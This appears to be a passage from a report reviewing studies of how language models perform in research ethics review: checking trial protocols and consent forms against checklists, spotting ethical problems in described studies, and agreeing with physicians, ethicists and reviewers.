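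According to the *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, the current version of the standard checklist for trial protocols, many protocols do not adequately describe their primary outcomes, how the researchers will measure adverse events, or how they calculated the sample size. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, the source of the labels that Vowels and Cummins used, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested for such gaps. They turned CONSORT, the matching checklist for published results, and the 2013 version of SPIRIT into 119 questions with fixed answer options. In February 2026 they asked GPT-5 these questions about 20 published protocols and the 20 articles reporting the same trials' results.

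GPT-5 answered each question using only the sentences that a smaller model, trained for the purpose, had picked out of these articles as relevant. It reached an F1 score of 0.82, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.89 when experts chose the sentences, and 0.48 when GPT-5 received the full text and had to find the evidence itself. Telling it to locate the relevant text first raised the score to only 0.59.

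That is a surprisingly poor result for a model as capable as GPT-5, and it would be worrying for a committee member who uploads a protocol and asks questions about it. However, the full-text trials covered only ten questions on five pairs of articles. The scoring may also have been unfair. The human experts worked from sentences selected in an earlier project, and any question without a selected sentence automatically got an answer such as "not reported". If GPT-5 found a relevant statement elsewhere in the article, its correct answer would have been marked wrong. Committees should still take the gap seriously until someone repeats the test on more articles.

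Jiang and colleagues also found that, when given the right sentences, the models were generally good at judging whether an article mentioned something, such as plans for care after the trial. They were worse at questions that required interpretation. For example, when asked whether an article gave the precision of the estimated effect, they sometimes accepted any confidence interval, even one that belonged to a different figure. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concluded that models were not yet reliable enough to check published trials against the reporting list on their own.

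### Checking a consent form against a list

In Britain, staff check the participant information against the Health Research Authority's *Participant Information Quality Standards* when they validate an application, before the committee meets to judge the study. The standards include explaining acronyms, giving the risks and benefits, saying that people may refuse or withdraw, and naming a contact for complaints. A language model looks well suited to these checks.

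*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on six clinical trial applications, using 32 standard questions about the participant information sheet. Two reviewers assessed the answers without knowing which product had written them. Claude was the most accurate and detected the most departures from the guidance.

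| | Average time (minutes) | Answers rated "very good" | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 77.6% | Fewest |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.6 | 56.7% | More than Claude |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.3 | 45.2% | Most |

All three products have changed a great deal since, so the ranking is of little use to a committee choosing one now. The size of the differences is more informative, because the products answered the same questions about the same documents. It means a hospital cannot assume that the chatbot it licenses will do as well as another one did. Hospitals are already making that choice. *Use of Microsoft Copilot Within Research for the Review of Study Documentation* (Cox, 2026) sets out permitted and prohibited uses of Copilot for the public hospital trusts in Hull and northern Lincolnshire.

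The 32 questions give up to 192 answers per product, but these cover only six applications. The questions are also mostly about form. The first is about undefined acronyms and the second is about departures from British spelling. About a third involve comparing the sheet with standard wording on data protection. The instruction on risk is to verify that the section exists and extract it.

The diabetes trial's consent form would do quite well on such a list because it has statements about risks and withdrawal. The question about alternatives would reveal that the form doesn't mention the option of staying on the usual tablets, which is one of the trial's five problems. Nothing on the list would reveal that the form also omits the blood sugar risk.

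A more specific list can do better. In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) turned guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into 18 rules for the parts of a consent form that cover the study's purpose, procedures, duration and risks. Under one rule, the form should address the risks of changing a participant's medical care, for example by stopping their current treatment and assigning them at random to a new drug or a placebo, as the diabetes trial does. With this rule in the prompt, a model only has to look for a statement about stopping the tablets, because the FDA has already done the harder work of foreseeing the problem.

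Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o use the rules to grade consent forms written by their own drafting software. On 100 trials, mostly of cancer treatments, they compared its grades with those of human annotators. For the procedures and risks sections, GPT-4o agreed with more than 80% of the annotators' passes and more than 85% of their fails. For purpose and duration, it agreed with a noticeably smaller share of the fails. *InformGen* describes this as GPT-4o being stricter than the annotators, but if a fail means a broken rule, as it normally would, the model was missing more faults. GPT-4o or its smaller version had also written the passages under review, and forms written by people may have different faults.

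A committee should put the rules in the prompt rather than rely on a chatbot to know them. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) cites an early report on 42 chat apps that offer help with ethics applications. Only five could describe what a committee does, which research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

### When the form says nothing

A much larger test used real consent forms, though for a narrower purpose. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim needs to know what its past consent forms allow it to do with trial data. Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, tested GPT-4.1 with retrieval on this task. The model answered 21 questions about each form, mostly with "yes", "no" or "not mentioned", and the company's specialists supplied the correct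 answers. The model took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a person, not counting the time needed to check its answers.

On the first 438 forms, 81.6% of the model's answers were correct. The team revised the prompts three times while working through 488 new forms, and accuracy reached 92.1% on the last 104. The specialists worked out the correct answers for the 488 forms while comparing them with the model's, which may have made the two sets of answers more alike.

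Even so, the model got every answer right on only 186 of the 488 forms (38%), because small error rates add up over 21 questions. If the errors had been spread randomly, only about 10% of the forms would have had none, so some forms must have been much harder than others. Results differed greatly by country. The model made no mistakes on 32 of 39 Polish forms, but managed this on only 6 of 51 Korean forms and 1 of 15 Japanese ones. The Japanese result gives further reason to doubt the perfect scores in the pilot study, which came from a single Japanese consent form.

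Of the wrong answers, 49% concerned points that the form did not mention. The model tended to infer a permission or a prohibition on these points.

| Correct answers, by what the form says | Permits it | Does not mention it | Forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data with independent outside researchers | 270 of 314 | 147 of 149 | 20 of 25 |
| Sharing data with affiliates or outside processors | 409 of 418 | 25 of 67 | 3 of 3 |
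| Using data to learn about any medicine | 272 of 282 | 88 of 192 | 4 of 14 |

This is a serious weakness for ethics review, because a completeness check is meant to find what a consent form leaves out. It is also hard to spot. The model quoted a real passage from the form for every decision, and its errors were in what it inferred from those passages. A committee member who confirms only that a quotation is genuine will miss the error.

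The model did worst when asked whether the form contained any other restriction on reusing the data. It found the restriction in 10 of the 108 forms that had one. Its overall accuracy on this question was 71%, below the 78% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. Amugongo and colleagues point out that restrictions have no standard phrasing and that human reviewers also find them difficult. Accuracy rose from 48% to 84% as the prompts improved, but because most forms contain no such restriction, accuracy can rise a lot without the model finding many more of them.

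### Statements that are present but misleading

The diabetes form's promise that participants may leave without penalty would satisfy both the British questions and the FDA guidance, even though the clinic pays participants only after the final visit. Under the guidance, the form should also explain, where applicable, whether someone who withdraws early will still be paid. If the clinic added a sentence disclosing its payment rule, the form would meet that requirement too, but the sentence would undermine the promise.

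Amugongo and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Some forms say that researchers may use the data "strictly for the purposes described", which forbids any use the form does not mention. The team added a question to detect such sentences and a fixed rule that changed every "not mentioned" to "no" when one was found. This was possible because the specialists knew which kind of sentence to look for. Without such help, a model may read too literally. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), which tested two models on a reporting checklist for rheumatology studies, suggests that heavy reliance on literal wording explains some of the models' differences from human reviewers.

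A model's consent text can also contain false statements, even when it covers the required content better than a doctor's. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (2026) compared consent texts by DeepSeek-V4-pro with doctors' texts for 70 patients receiving targeted drugs at a Beijing hospital. The forms were for treatment, not research, but the elements are similar. Three rheumatologists who did not know the source of each text gave the model's versions a median score of 60, against 50 for the doctors', with better marks for risks, benefits and alternatives. However, 27% of the model's texts contained hallucinations, while none of the doctors' did.

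To catch a false statement, the reviewer has to compare the form with another source, usually the protocol. In a similar test in *InformGen*, Wang and colleagues took up to five key facts per section from consent forms written by people and asked GPT-4o whether a generated text stated each one correctly. Depending on the section, GPT-4o accepted as correct between 5% and 21% of the facts that human annotators had marked as wrong or missing. GPT-4o was given the facts to check, but a reviewer has to find them. If the protocol gives a duration of twelve weeks and the consent form gives sixteen, the reviewer has to find both numbers and notice that they conflict.

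Checking a consent form for missing statements can't establish whether it meets one of the FDA rules. Under that rule, a form need not describe every possible risk, especially if the length would overwhelm the reader, but it should describe the more likely and more serious risks so that people can understand them. A form might list sixty side effects in alphabetical order, with liver failure between itching and nausea. No risk would be missing, but a patient could easily overlook the one that might be fatal.

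## Finding ethical problems in a described study

A checklist can only help a model find flaws that someone has foreseen. To find other flaws, a committee needs a reviewer who can read a description of a study and notice what is wrong with it. An early test of whether general-purpose models can do this came from Bahrain in February 2024. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) gave four models seven validated case studies and asked them questions about each one.

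### Seven cases, then ten

The questions covered the eligibility criteria, the participants' vulnerability, what the consent form should disclose, the risks and benefits, and the justification for using a placebo. Another prompt asked the models to write a consent form for the study.

All four models answered every question about every case, but this is weak evidence of ability because a chatbot will answer almost any question about a clinical trial. With a single prompt, the models did poorly in some cases on whether the placebo was suitable, what risks the participants faced, and how the researchers could reduce those risks. Further prompts improved the answers on all three. The four models gave similar answers on most points, so the results depended more on the question than on the model.

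The three weak points all require more than general knowledge of research ethics. Whether a placebo is acceptable, for example, depends on what treatment the patients would otherwise get, how well it works, and how much harm they would suffer by going without it for the length of the study. A model can write something sensible about eligibility or consent for almost any trial, because those requirements hardly change from one study to the next.

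Risk is also the area where committees could most use help. The committees that Lidz and colleagues recorded almost always discussed consent but often passed over risk. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses would mostly duplicate what committees already do well.

The consent forms that the models wrote had a similar gap. Every form contained all the fundamental elements, but Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found jargon, understated benefits and missing risks. It seems unwise to have the same model draft a form and then review it, since it may well miss the same risks both times.

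Four models each gave answers on seven cases, but the answers were mostly alike, so the 28 sets provide little more evidence than seven would. For the same reason, a committee that used a second chatbot to check the first would probably gain less than it hoped.

The two researchers then tested three AI platforms on ten cases about the main functions of an ethics committee, and compared the answers with good clinical practice guidelines, which set standards for running trials. According to ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, the platforms effectively identified violations, conflicts of interest, vulnerable populations and gaps in standard operating procedures (an organisation's written working rules). They also gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review and wrote operating procedures.

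This result is broader than the first one but not much more certain. ADA News gives one verdict for all three platforms and uses the word "effectively" instead of reporting a rate. The ten cases had to cover at least five functions, so each function had only about two cases unless some cases covered several. Writing operating procedures is administrative work, so success at it is not evidence that a platform can find a problem in a protocol.

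### What a leading question gives away

In the invented diabetes trial, someone who asks a model "is the placebo justified?" has already identified the placebo as a possible ethical problem, so the model only has to argue for or against it. A committee member who reads the application without that hint may first have to work out, from a table of clinic visits and a paragraph on study drugs, that people with a treatable disease will go untreated. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan asked about placebos, so the models didn't have to find that possible problem themselves.

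A leading question can also let a model score well by guessing. If testers ask about placebos only where the placebo is a problem, a model that always objects gets every case right. Testers can prevent this by asking the same question about trials in which a placebo is acceptable, such as a trial for a mild complaint that has no effective treatment, and counting how often the model wrongly objects.

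The improvement with further prompts is hard to interpret for a related reason. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, connect it with prompting technique, such as breaking a complex task into smaller steps or combining several very specific prompts. They may be right, but a tester who sees a weak answer about risks and asks about risks again has also hinted that something is missing. The better answers could come from better reasoning or from the hint. To distinguish between these explanations, testers could fix the whole series of prompts in advance and run it on every case, including cases with nothing wrong.

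To catch common problems, a committee could also ask a fixed series of questions about every trial, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* did for participant information sheets. The questions could include what treatment the patients give up and when the doctors would step in.

Mori and colleagues give a small demonstration of how much the question matters, although they did not design it as an experiment. They described the same study twice to the early-2023 version of ChatGPT and changed only the question at the end. In the study, researchers would use a needle to draw fluid from around the spinal cords of 100 people with dementia (a lumbar puncture) and relate proteins in the fluid to the speed of their mental decline.

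When asked what ethical considerations the study required, ChatGPT did not mention who would consent for patients who could no longer decide for themselves. When asked what informed consent the study required, it began with consent from "the participants or their authorized representatives". When then asked whether dementia mattered when giving explanations, it recommended plain language, repetition, and consent from a relative or guardian if the patient could not give it.

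The answers about risk differed in the same way. The answer to the open question gave two examples of complications, headache and infection. The answer to a direct question about risks listed headache in up to 40% of patients, infection, allergic reactions, back pain, and bleeding that could in rare cases cause paralysis or death.

The model could produce the relevant facts, but it did not include them when asked the open question. Mori and colleagues conclude that detailed questioning gives more accurate and comprehensive answers. That is true, but it is less helpful to a committee than it sounds, because members must spot the dementia problem themselves before they can ask about it. Otherwise, they get the incomplete answer.

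### The same headings for every study

Four of the eleven questions that Mori and colleagues asked were about ChatGPT itself, such as whether it had learned the Declaration of Helsinki. A chatbot's description of its own training is weak evidence of what it can do. One of the four was about Japan's national guidelines for medical research. ChatGPT's answer never mentioned Japan and treated the guidelines' title as a general name for a group of international documents, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report. The researchers nevertheless took the answer as a sign that ChatGPT understood the Japanese guidelines.

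Three more questions were the narrow ones about consent, dementia and risks. The remaining four were open questions, one each about the dementia blood-test study, the depression study, the lumbar puncture study, and a study that would give pancreatic cancer patients a drug normally used for skin cancer. This use is "off-label", meaning that the drug's licence does not cover pancreatic cancer.

The other two answers also overlapped with the blood-test and depression answers. All four had the same seven headings: informed consent, confidentiality and privacy, risk minimisation, beneficence, justice, deception, and data management. Each also had an eighth, which was vulnerability for both the lumbar puncture and the cancer study. Even the eighth section was less specific than it looked, because the depression, dementia and pancreatic cancer answers all used the same sentence there, word for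 word, about screening participants and having support available during and after the study.

Usually only a single example under a heading changed. ChatGPT mentioned infection from blood sampling, magnetic fields from the scanner, headache after the lumbar puncture, and monitoring for side effects of the cancer drug. Most of these examples were apt. Two research ethics experts discussed the answers and compared them with published work. The paper describes ChatGPT's understanding of the risks of lumbar puncture as professional, but calls the answers generally superficial, with no specific measures to deal with psychological effects.

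Some of the standard advice did not fit the studies. All four answers warned against recruiting only people from vulnerable populations who may be less able to give informed consent. In the two dementia studies, every participant would have dementia, so the researchers could not follow this advice without changing whom they studied. Mori and colleagues report the warning without objecting to it.

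A description of about thirty words gives any reviewer little to be specific about. But a human expert would still have asked who consents for a patient with advanced dementia, or why someone with pancreatic cancer should get a skin cancer drug and whether they would miss standard chemotherapy. Mori and colleagues suggest that the way ChatGPT was optimised in training minimised the opinions it gave, but their test could not confirm this. ChatGPT gave consistent answers when the questions were repeated, so its list was not a one-off.

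The researchers used no scoring tool and did not compare the answers with a committee's, so their test yields no success rate. If they had scored the answers by topic, ChatGPT might have achieved high recall, because a model that lists every standard concern will rarely miss a topic, even if it has not understood the study.

### Scoring a generic answer and a specific one

Suppose a hospital wants to compare two doses of a blood thinner in 300 people who have just had a hip replacement. A tester takes a sound protocol for this trial and plants three defects in it:

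- Nurses will seek consent in the recovery room, within two hours of surgery, from patients who are still on strong opioids.
- The trial admits patients with severe kidney disease, although the protocol's own background section states that the kidneys clear the drug from the body.
- The researchers will post an "anonymous" dataset online that includes each patient's date of birth, postcode and date of surgery.

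One model gives an answer with six points: participants must give informed consent, researchers must minimise risks and keep data confidential, the study should benefit society, participant selection must be fair, and investigators should declare conflicts of interest. All six are correct, but none depends on the details of the protocol.

Another model's answer contains three specific points: patients on opioids cannot properly weigh up a trial two hours after an operation; the drug will build up in people whose kidneys are failing and may cause serious bleeding; and the trial does not pay for the extra journeys to hospital. The third point is fair but is not one of the planted defects, and the answer omits the dataset.

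Most committee members would much rather have the second answer, but whether it gets the better score depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Generic answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, if raising the defect's topic is enough | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Precision, on the same rule | 3/6 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| F1, on the same rule | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Recall, with half marks for the topic and full marks for the defect | 1.5/3 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
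| Recall, if the answer must identify the defect | 0/3 = 0% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Topics raised for the flawed protocol but not for the sound one | 0/3 = 0% | 2/3 = 67% |

If the marker accepts any mention of the right topic, the generic answer has higher recall but lower precision than the specific answer, and the two have equal F1 scores, which combine both measures. If the marker gives half marks for partial answers, the specific answer is ahead by only 17 percentage points.

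To earn marks, an answer must identify what is wrong in this particular protocol. "Researchers must obtain informed consent" earns no marks, because the nurses in the recovery room are already obtaining consent, at least formally. The answer has to link the problem with consent to the opioids or the timing. Markers will sometimes disagree about whether a comment is specific enough, so at least two should mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it.

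With the method in the last row of the table, the tester can separate the answers in the same way using less judgement. The tester also gives each model the sound protocol, in which nurses seek consent a week before surgery, the trial excludes patients with severe kidney disease, and the dataset stays private. The generic answer does not change, so none of its three apparent finds counts. The specific answer keeps its point about journeys but loses those about opioids and kidneys, so both of these count as finds.

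With this method, if the specific model also made a minor comment about consent in the sound protocol, a marker who looked only at topics would cancel its genuine find about the opioids. The tester also needs to run both versions several times, because a topic may appear or disappear by chance. It's safest to use the control and the strict marking rule together.

Committee members can do a rougher version of this test without an answer key by pasting a model's comment into a review of an unrelated trial and checking whether it still fits. Most of ChatGPT's comments on the four studies could be moved from one review to another unchanged.

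### A complete proposal and newer models

The closest test of newer models on a complete document concerns social science, not medicine. In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj used a real research proposal of about 1,700 words. The proposed study would collect YouTube and TikTok videos on beauty products made by or for young girls and examine how the language in them had changed. The researchers ran the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the proposal five times each. Two trained ethicists, one with more than ten years' experience in clinical trials, reviewed it under nearly the same instructions. Two of the researchers then sorted the points in all twelve reports into distinct issues.

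The prompt included instructions to be specific to the study and avoid generic commentary, along with seven common categories to consider: informed consent, the ratio of risk to benefit, privacy and confidentiality, vulnerable populations, scientific validity, fair subject selection, and conflicts of interest. The ethicists saw the same list, and both they and the models could go beyond it. The table below divides the issues by whether they roughly fit one of those categories.

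| Issue raised | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5 runs) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits a category in the prompt** | | | |
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable population | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in subject selection | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
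| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fits none of them** | | | |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with the platforms' rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is research on human subjects at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By a simple count of issues, the models did well. All ten of their reports included the three issues that both ethicists had raised. One ethicist listed ten issues. The other ethicist's report contained three of these, while GPT-4o's reports contained 6.2 on average and Claude's 5.6.

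This is the lenient measure, though. The researchers recorded whether each issue was present in a report, so a longer list will match more of anyone else's. The ethicist who matched only three issues had listed just five, while the models averaged 7.6. Perhaps that ethicist thought only five mattered. Hey and colleagues stress that the number of issues raised does not measure a review's quality, and that a good review of some proposals would raise none.

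The models were much better at finding the issues in the table that fit a category in the prompt. Across ten reports, they found the nine issues that fit in 63 of 90 cases (70%) and the five that didn't in 6 of 50 (12%). The ethicists found both kinds at similar rates, 10 of 18 (56%) and 5 of 10 (50%).

This comparison somewhat favours the ethicists, because one or other of them supplied each of the table's five issues outside the categories. The table also omits an exception. Several of the models' reports covered how the researchers would share their findings responsibly, which neither the prompt nor the ethicists had mentioned. The models did not simply repeat the prompt either, since only one report in ten mentioned conflicts of interest. Nobody can tell how much the list helped without a second set of runs on a prompt that named no categories. The pattern still fits the lumbar puncture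 study, where ChatGPT gave the relevant answer once the question pointed towards it.

An ethicist asked whether collecting public videos, with no contact with the people in them, counts as research on human subjects. In the United States that question comes first, because it determines whether the rules on ethics review apply. None of the ten reports raised it. Hey and colleagues think that more runs might have raised the question, or that such points need interpretive judgement that the models do not supply without explicit prompting.

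They are also suspicious of how regular the reports were. Each contained six to nine issues, and eight was the most common number for both models. They attribute this more to the models' usual answer length than to anything in the proposal. ChatGPT's four open answers in early 2023 also had eight headings each. If a model finds about eight problems in whatever it reads, a committee can't use the number it finds in a particular protocol to judge how flawed that protocol is. A tester could check this by including a few studies that have almost nothing wrong with them.

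A tool designer may still have good reason to name the categories in the prompt. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that sends a social science proposal to Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions covering twelve principles. Six always apply, including informed consent and confidentiality. The other six apply where relevant, including cultural sensitivity and the choice between naming participants and keeping them anonymous. The prototype is for researchers preparing an application, and it does not accept clinical research. Even a generic reminder helps a researcher who has never considered anonymity. But the prompt supplies the headings, so their appearance in the tool's report is not evidence that the model found anything. A test of such a tool would have to score what the model writes under each heading.

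Medicine does not yet seem to have an equivalent test that asks the models of late 2026 an open question about full clinical protocols. Ding, Shi and colleagues wrote in *Mirror* (February 2026) that research on models in ethics review was sparse and that existing tests covered only a narrow set of tasks. They also claimed that general-purpose models often overlook subtle ethical distinctions. That agrees with Mori and colleagues' results, but Ding and colleagues used the claim to argue for building a specialised system, and general-purpose models have improved since ChatGPT's first months.

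*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) audited the recommendations that models give on cases in medical ethics, which is easier to set up than a test of whether they can find problems in a protocol. An ethical dilemma usually comes with the conflict already stated, so a model can give a thoughtful recommendation without having to find the problem in a hundred pages of dosing schedules and visit tables. Running a current model on full protocols, with planted defects and sound versions as controls, would take little effort compared with the expert work of preparing the protocols and marking the answers.

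## Reaching a decision and comparing it with the committee's

Finding the problems in a study doesn't settle whether the study may go ahead. The two reviewers of the invented diabetes trial agreed on every problem but not on the decision. To test how a model decides, a researcher could give it the documents a committee received and compare its verdict with the committee's.

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing a general-purpose model's decisions on real medical protocols with a committee's. So there is no approval rate or chance-corrected agreement to report, whether for verdicts, levels of review or requested changes. The nearest studies did not ask models for a decision. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* tested only extraction, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested only checks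 against national standards, and Hey and colleagues examined only the issues that models and ethicists raised.

The level of review would be the easiest of these decisions to test, because the federal decision charts that Hall and colleagues used could serve as the answer key.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Some comes from medical ethics questions that both models and physicians answered, and some from tests in which models judged scientific papers and hypotheses.

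### Medical ethics questions

In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on 52 topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual, prompting them for ambiguous, difficult scenarios. Each model then answered all the questions, and twelve physicians each answered a random tenth of them. The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. The physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time.

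The last two figures are nearly the same, so a physician was about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician.

The numbers don't justify Soffer and colleagues' suggestion that the models' consistency could make them useful as consultants. The models learned from similar text and wrote the questions themselves, so they could easily agree for reasons unrelated to being right. The study had no independent answer key to check them against, and the percentages include agreement by chance.

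The models agreed least about placebo controls (55.6%), conflicts of interest (61.1%) and informed consent (63.9%), and most about expert witnesses (93.1%). Ethics committees routinely deal with the first three topics but rarely with expert witnesses, so the average of 76.8% probably overstates how far these models would agree about protocols. However, each topic had only 24 questions.

The task also differs from protocol review. Most of the questions concerned patient care, and the possible answers were supplied. The physicians answered alone, while committee members discuss a study before they vote and can change each other's minds.

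Even when experts agree with each other much more than Soffer's physicians did, models can still disagree with them. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) put 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and three models. The physicians agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73), but the two groups often gave different answers.

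| | Matches with the physicians' majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 |

Gemini did no better than chance. Disagreement among experts can't explain these results, which show why agreement among several chatbots is poor evidence that the chatbots are right.

One published case helps explain what went wrong. A nine-year-old girl falls at school, and her teacher takes her to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's best interest. Its reasoning did not mention her parents, so the answer does not show that Gemini gives a child's welfare more weight than her parents' right to decide. When the researchers asked instead whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority",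 Gemini answered no and explained that a guardian had to consent.

So the wrong verdict came from missing a problem that the new wording pointed to. Mugu and colleagues kept revising their prompts on the same 44 cases until they could remove no more disagreements. The models then matched the physicians on 38 to 40 of those cases, but because the prompts had been revised to fit them, this is weak evidence of how the models would do on new cases.

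### Sixty dilemmas without an answer key

Mitsuyama and colleagues' audit, published in October 2026, measured only what the models recommended and how consistently, so it did not need an answer key. They wrote 60 dilemmas, typically about 18 words long, each ending with a question about whether to take a proposed action. They put every dilemma to five models three times, with the randomness of the output set to the minimum.

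| | "Yes" answers | Same answer in all three runs | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 of 180 (44%) | 51 of 60 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 of 177 (42%) | 59 of 59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 70 of 180 (39%) | 57 of 60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 of 180 (39%) | 54 of 60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 of 180 (17%) | 60 of 60 | 0.80 |

None of the five models approved most of the actions it was asked about. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models approve everything, because nobody knows how many of the 60 actions should have been approved. The rates are not comparable with those of ethics committees, because the researchers wrote the cases as dilemmas, whereas most protocols that reach a committee are acceptable or nearly so.

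Stable answers are not necessarily good ones. Llama-3-8B, a small and older model, never changed its answer, but it answered no in five of every six cases, and a program that always answered no would be just as stable. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to stability. Gemini reported the highest confidence and changed its answer on six cases, while Claude reported the lowest and changed none.

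Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.55. Much of the disagreement came from Llama. The other four models all agreed on 45 (76%) of the 59 cases that all five answered.

The models agreed much less on research ethics. On the nine such cases that all five answered, agreement fell to 60% and kappa to 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.41). The models split on seven of the nine. Four of those splits were three to two, which is half of all the three-to-two splits in the audit. Claude refused to answer the tenth research case in all three runs.

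If that pattern held for real protocols, a committee's choice of chatbot would often decide what advice it got. Nine cases are far too few to establish this, and Mitsuyama and colleagues treat the comparison between subjects as exploratory. The format may also have caused some of the low agreement. Whether a study is acceptable usually depends on the size of the risk, the alternatives and the safeguards, and 18 words leave no room for these. Models, like people, will reach different verdicts if they fill the gaps with different assumptions.

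The models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. The researchers compared explanations for seven cases in which all five models' verdicts were no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. This matters in ethics review because the reasons determine what the investigators have to change. They have to redesign a trial if the committee defers it because the placebo is unsafe, but only revise the consent form if the problem is unclear wording.

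### Papers and hypotheses that should get a no

Conference reviewing provides thousands of real submissions with human judgements attached, which medical ethics questions lack. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used 11,513 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had scored the papers from 1 to 10. The study counted an average of 6 or more as "accept" and anything lower as "reject", which made 59.5% of the papers rejects. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then scored the same papers from their titles and abstracts alone.

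With the same cut-off of 6, the model rejected only 0.5% of the papers it should have rejected. Its kappa with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.004. Huang and Zhou call this "reject blindness".

This was partly because the model scored nearly every paper above the cut-off. In a smaller sample of 232 papers, 97% scored between 6 and 8. The model still gave somewhat higher scores to the papers that reviewers liked, so Huang and Zhou raised the cut-off until the model rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the reviewers. Kappa rose to 0.112, the best result of any method they tried on the full set.

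That is still very low. At these rejection rates, it means agreement on about 57% of papers, which is worse than the 59.5% a program would get by rejecting every paper. A single human reviewer, measured against the average of the paper's other reviewers, had a kappa of 0.341, which is not very high but is much better than the model's.

Changing the cut-off closed about a third of the gap between the model's original 0.004 and the human 0.341, which suggests that leniency explains roughly that much. The rest has other causes, such as ranking the papers differently, having only the abstract, and noise. Repeated ratings of the same paper varied a good deal, and in the smaller sample the average of five ratings tracked the reviewers better than a single rating did.

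Programme committees make the conference's decisions after discussion, so the reviewers' scores only approximate them. Huang and Zhou repeated the analysis with the recorded decisions and got much the same result. The recalibrated ratings did 0.3 percentage points better than a program that rejects everything.

Leniency varied a lot between models. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o-mini scored papers 2.1 points too high on average, Llama 3.3 70B 3.4 points too high and GPT-OSS-120B only 1.0 point too high. Huang and Zhou also cite a benchmark of twelve models, most of which rated papers more generously than human reviewers did. Leniency is therefore common, but a committee could not assume that its own chatbot was equally lenient.

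Another way to deal with generous scoring is to ask the model which of two papers is better and build a ranking from many such comparisons. On the 232 papers, this method rejected 66.4% of those that the reviewers had scored below 6, against 4.3% for direct ratings. Much of the advantage came from spreading the scores out, and it disappeared once Huang and Zhou adjusted the cut-offs. The method would suit ethics review badly in any case, because a committee can't refuse a trial for being worse than another, the way a conference with limited space can refuse a paper.

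*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) drew on a much larger group of human experts. The researchers invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated from puzzles in those scientists' own papers. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. They then gave the same rating scales to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web.

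The title covers two findings, and the one about judgement bears on protocol review. The AI judges rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ones harshly. No AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. The other finding, that models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent, concerns how they generate ideas and has little to do with reviewing a protocol.

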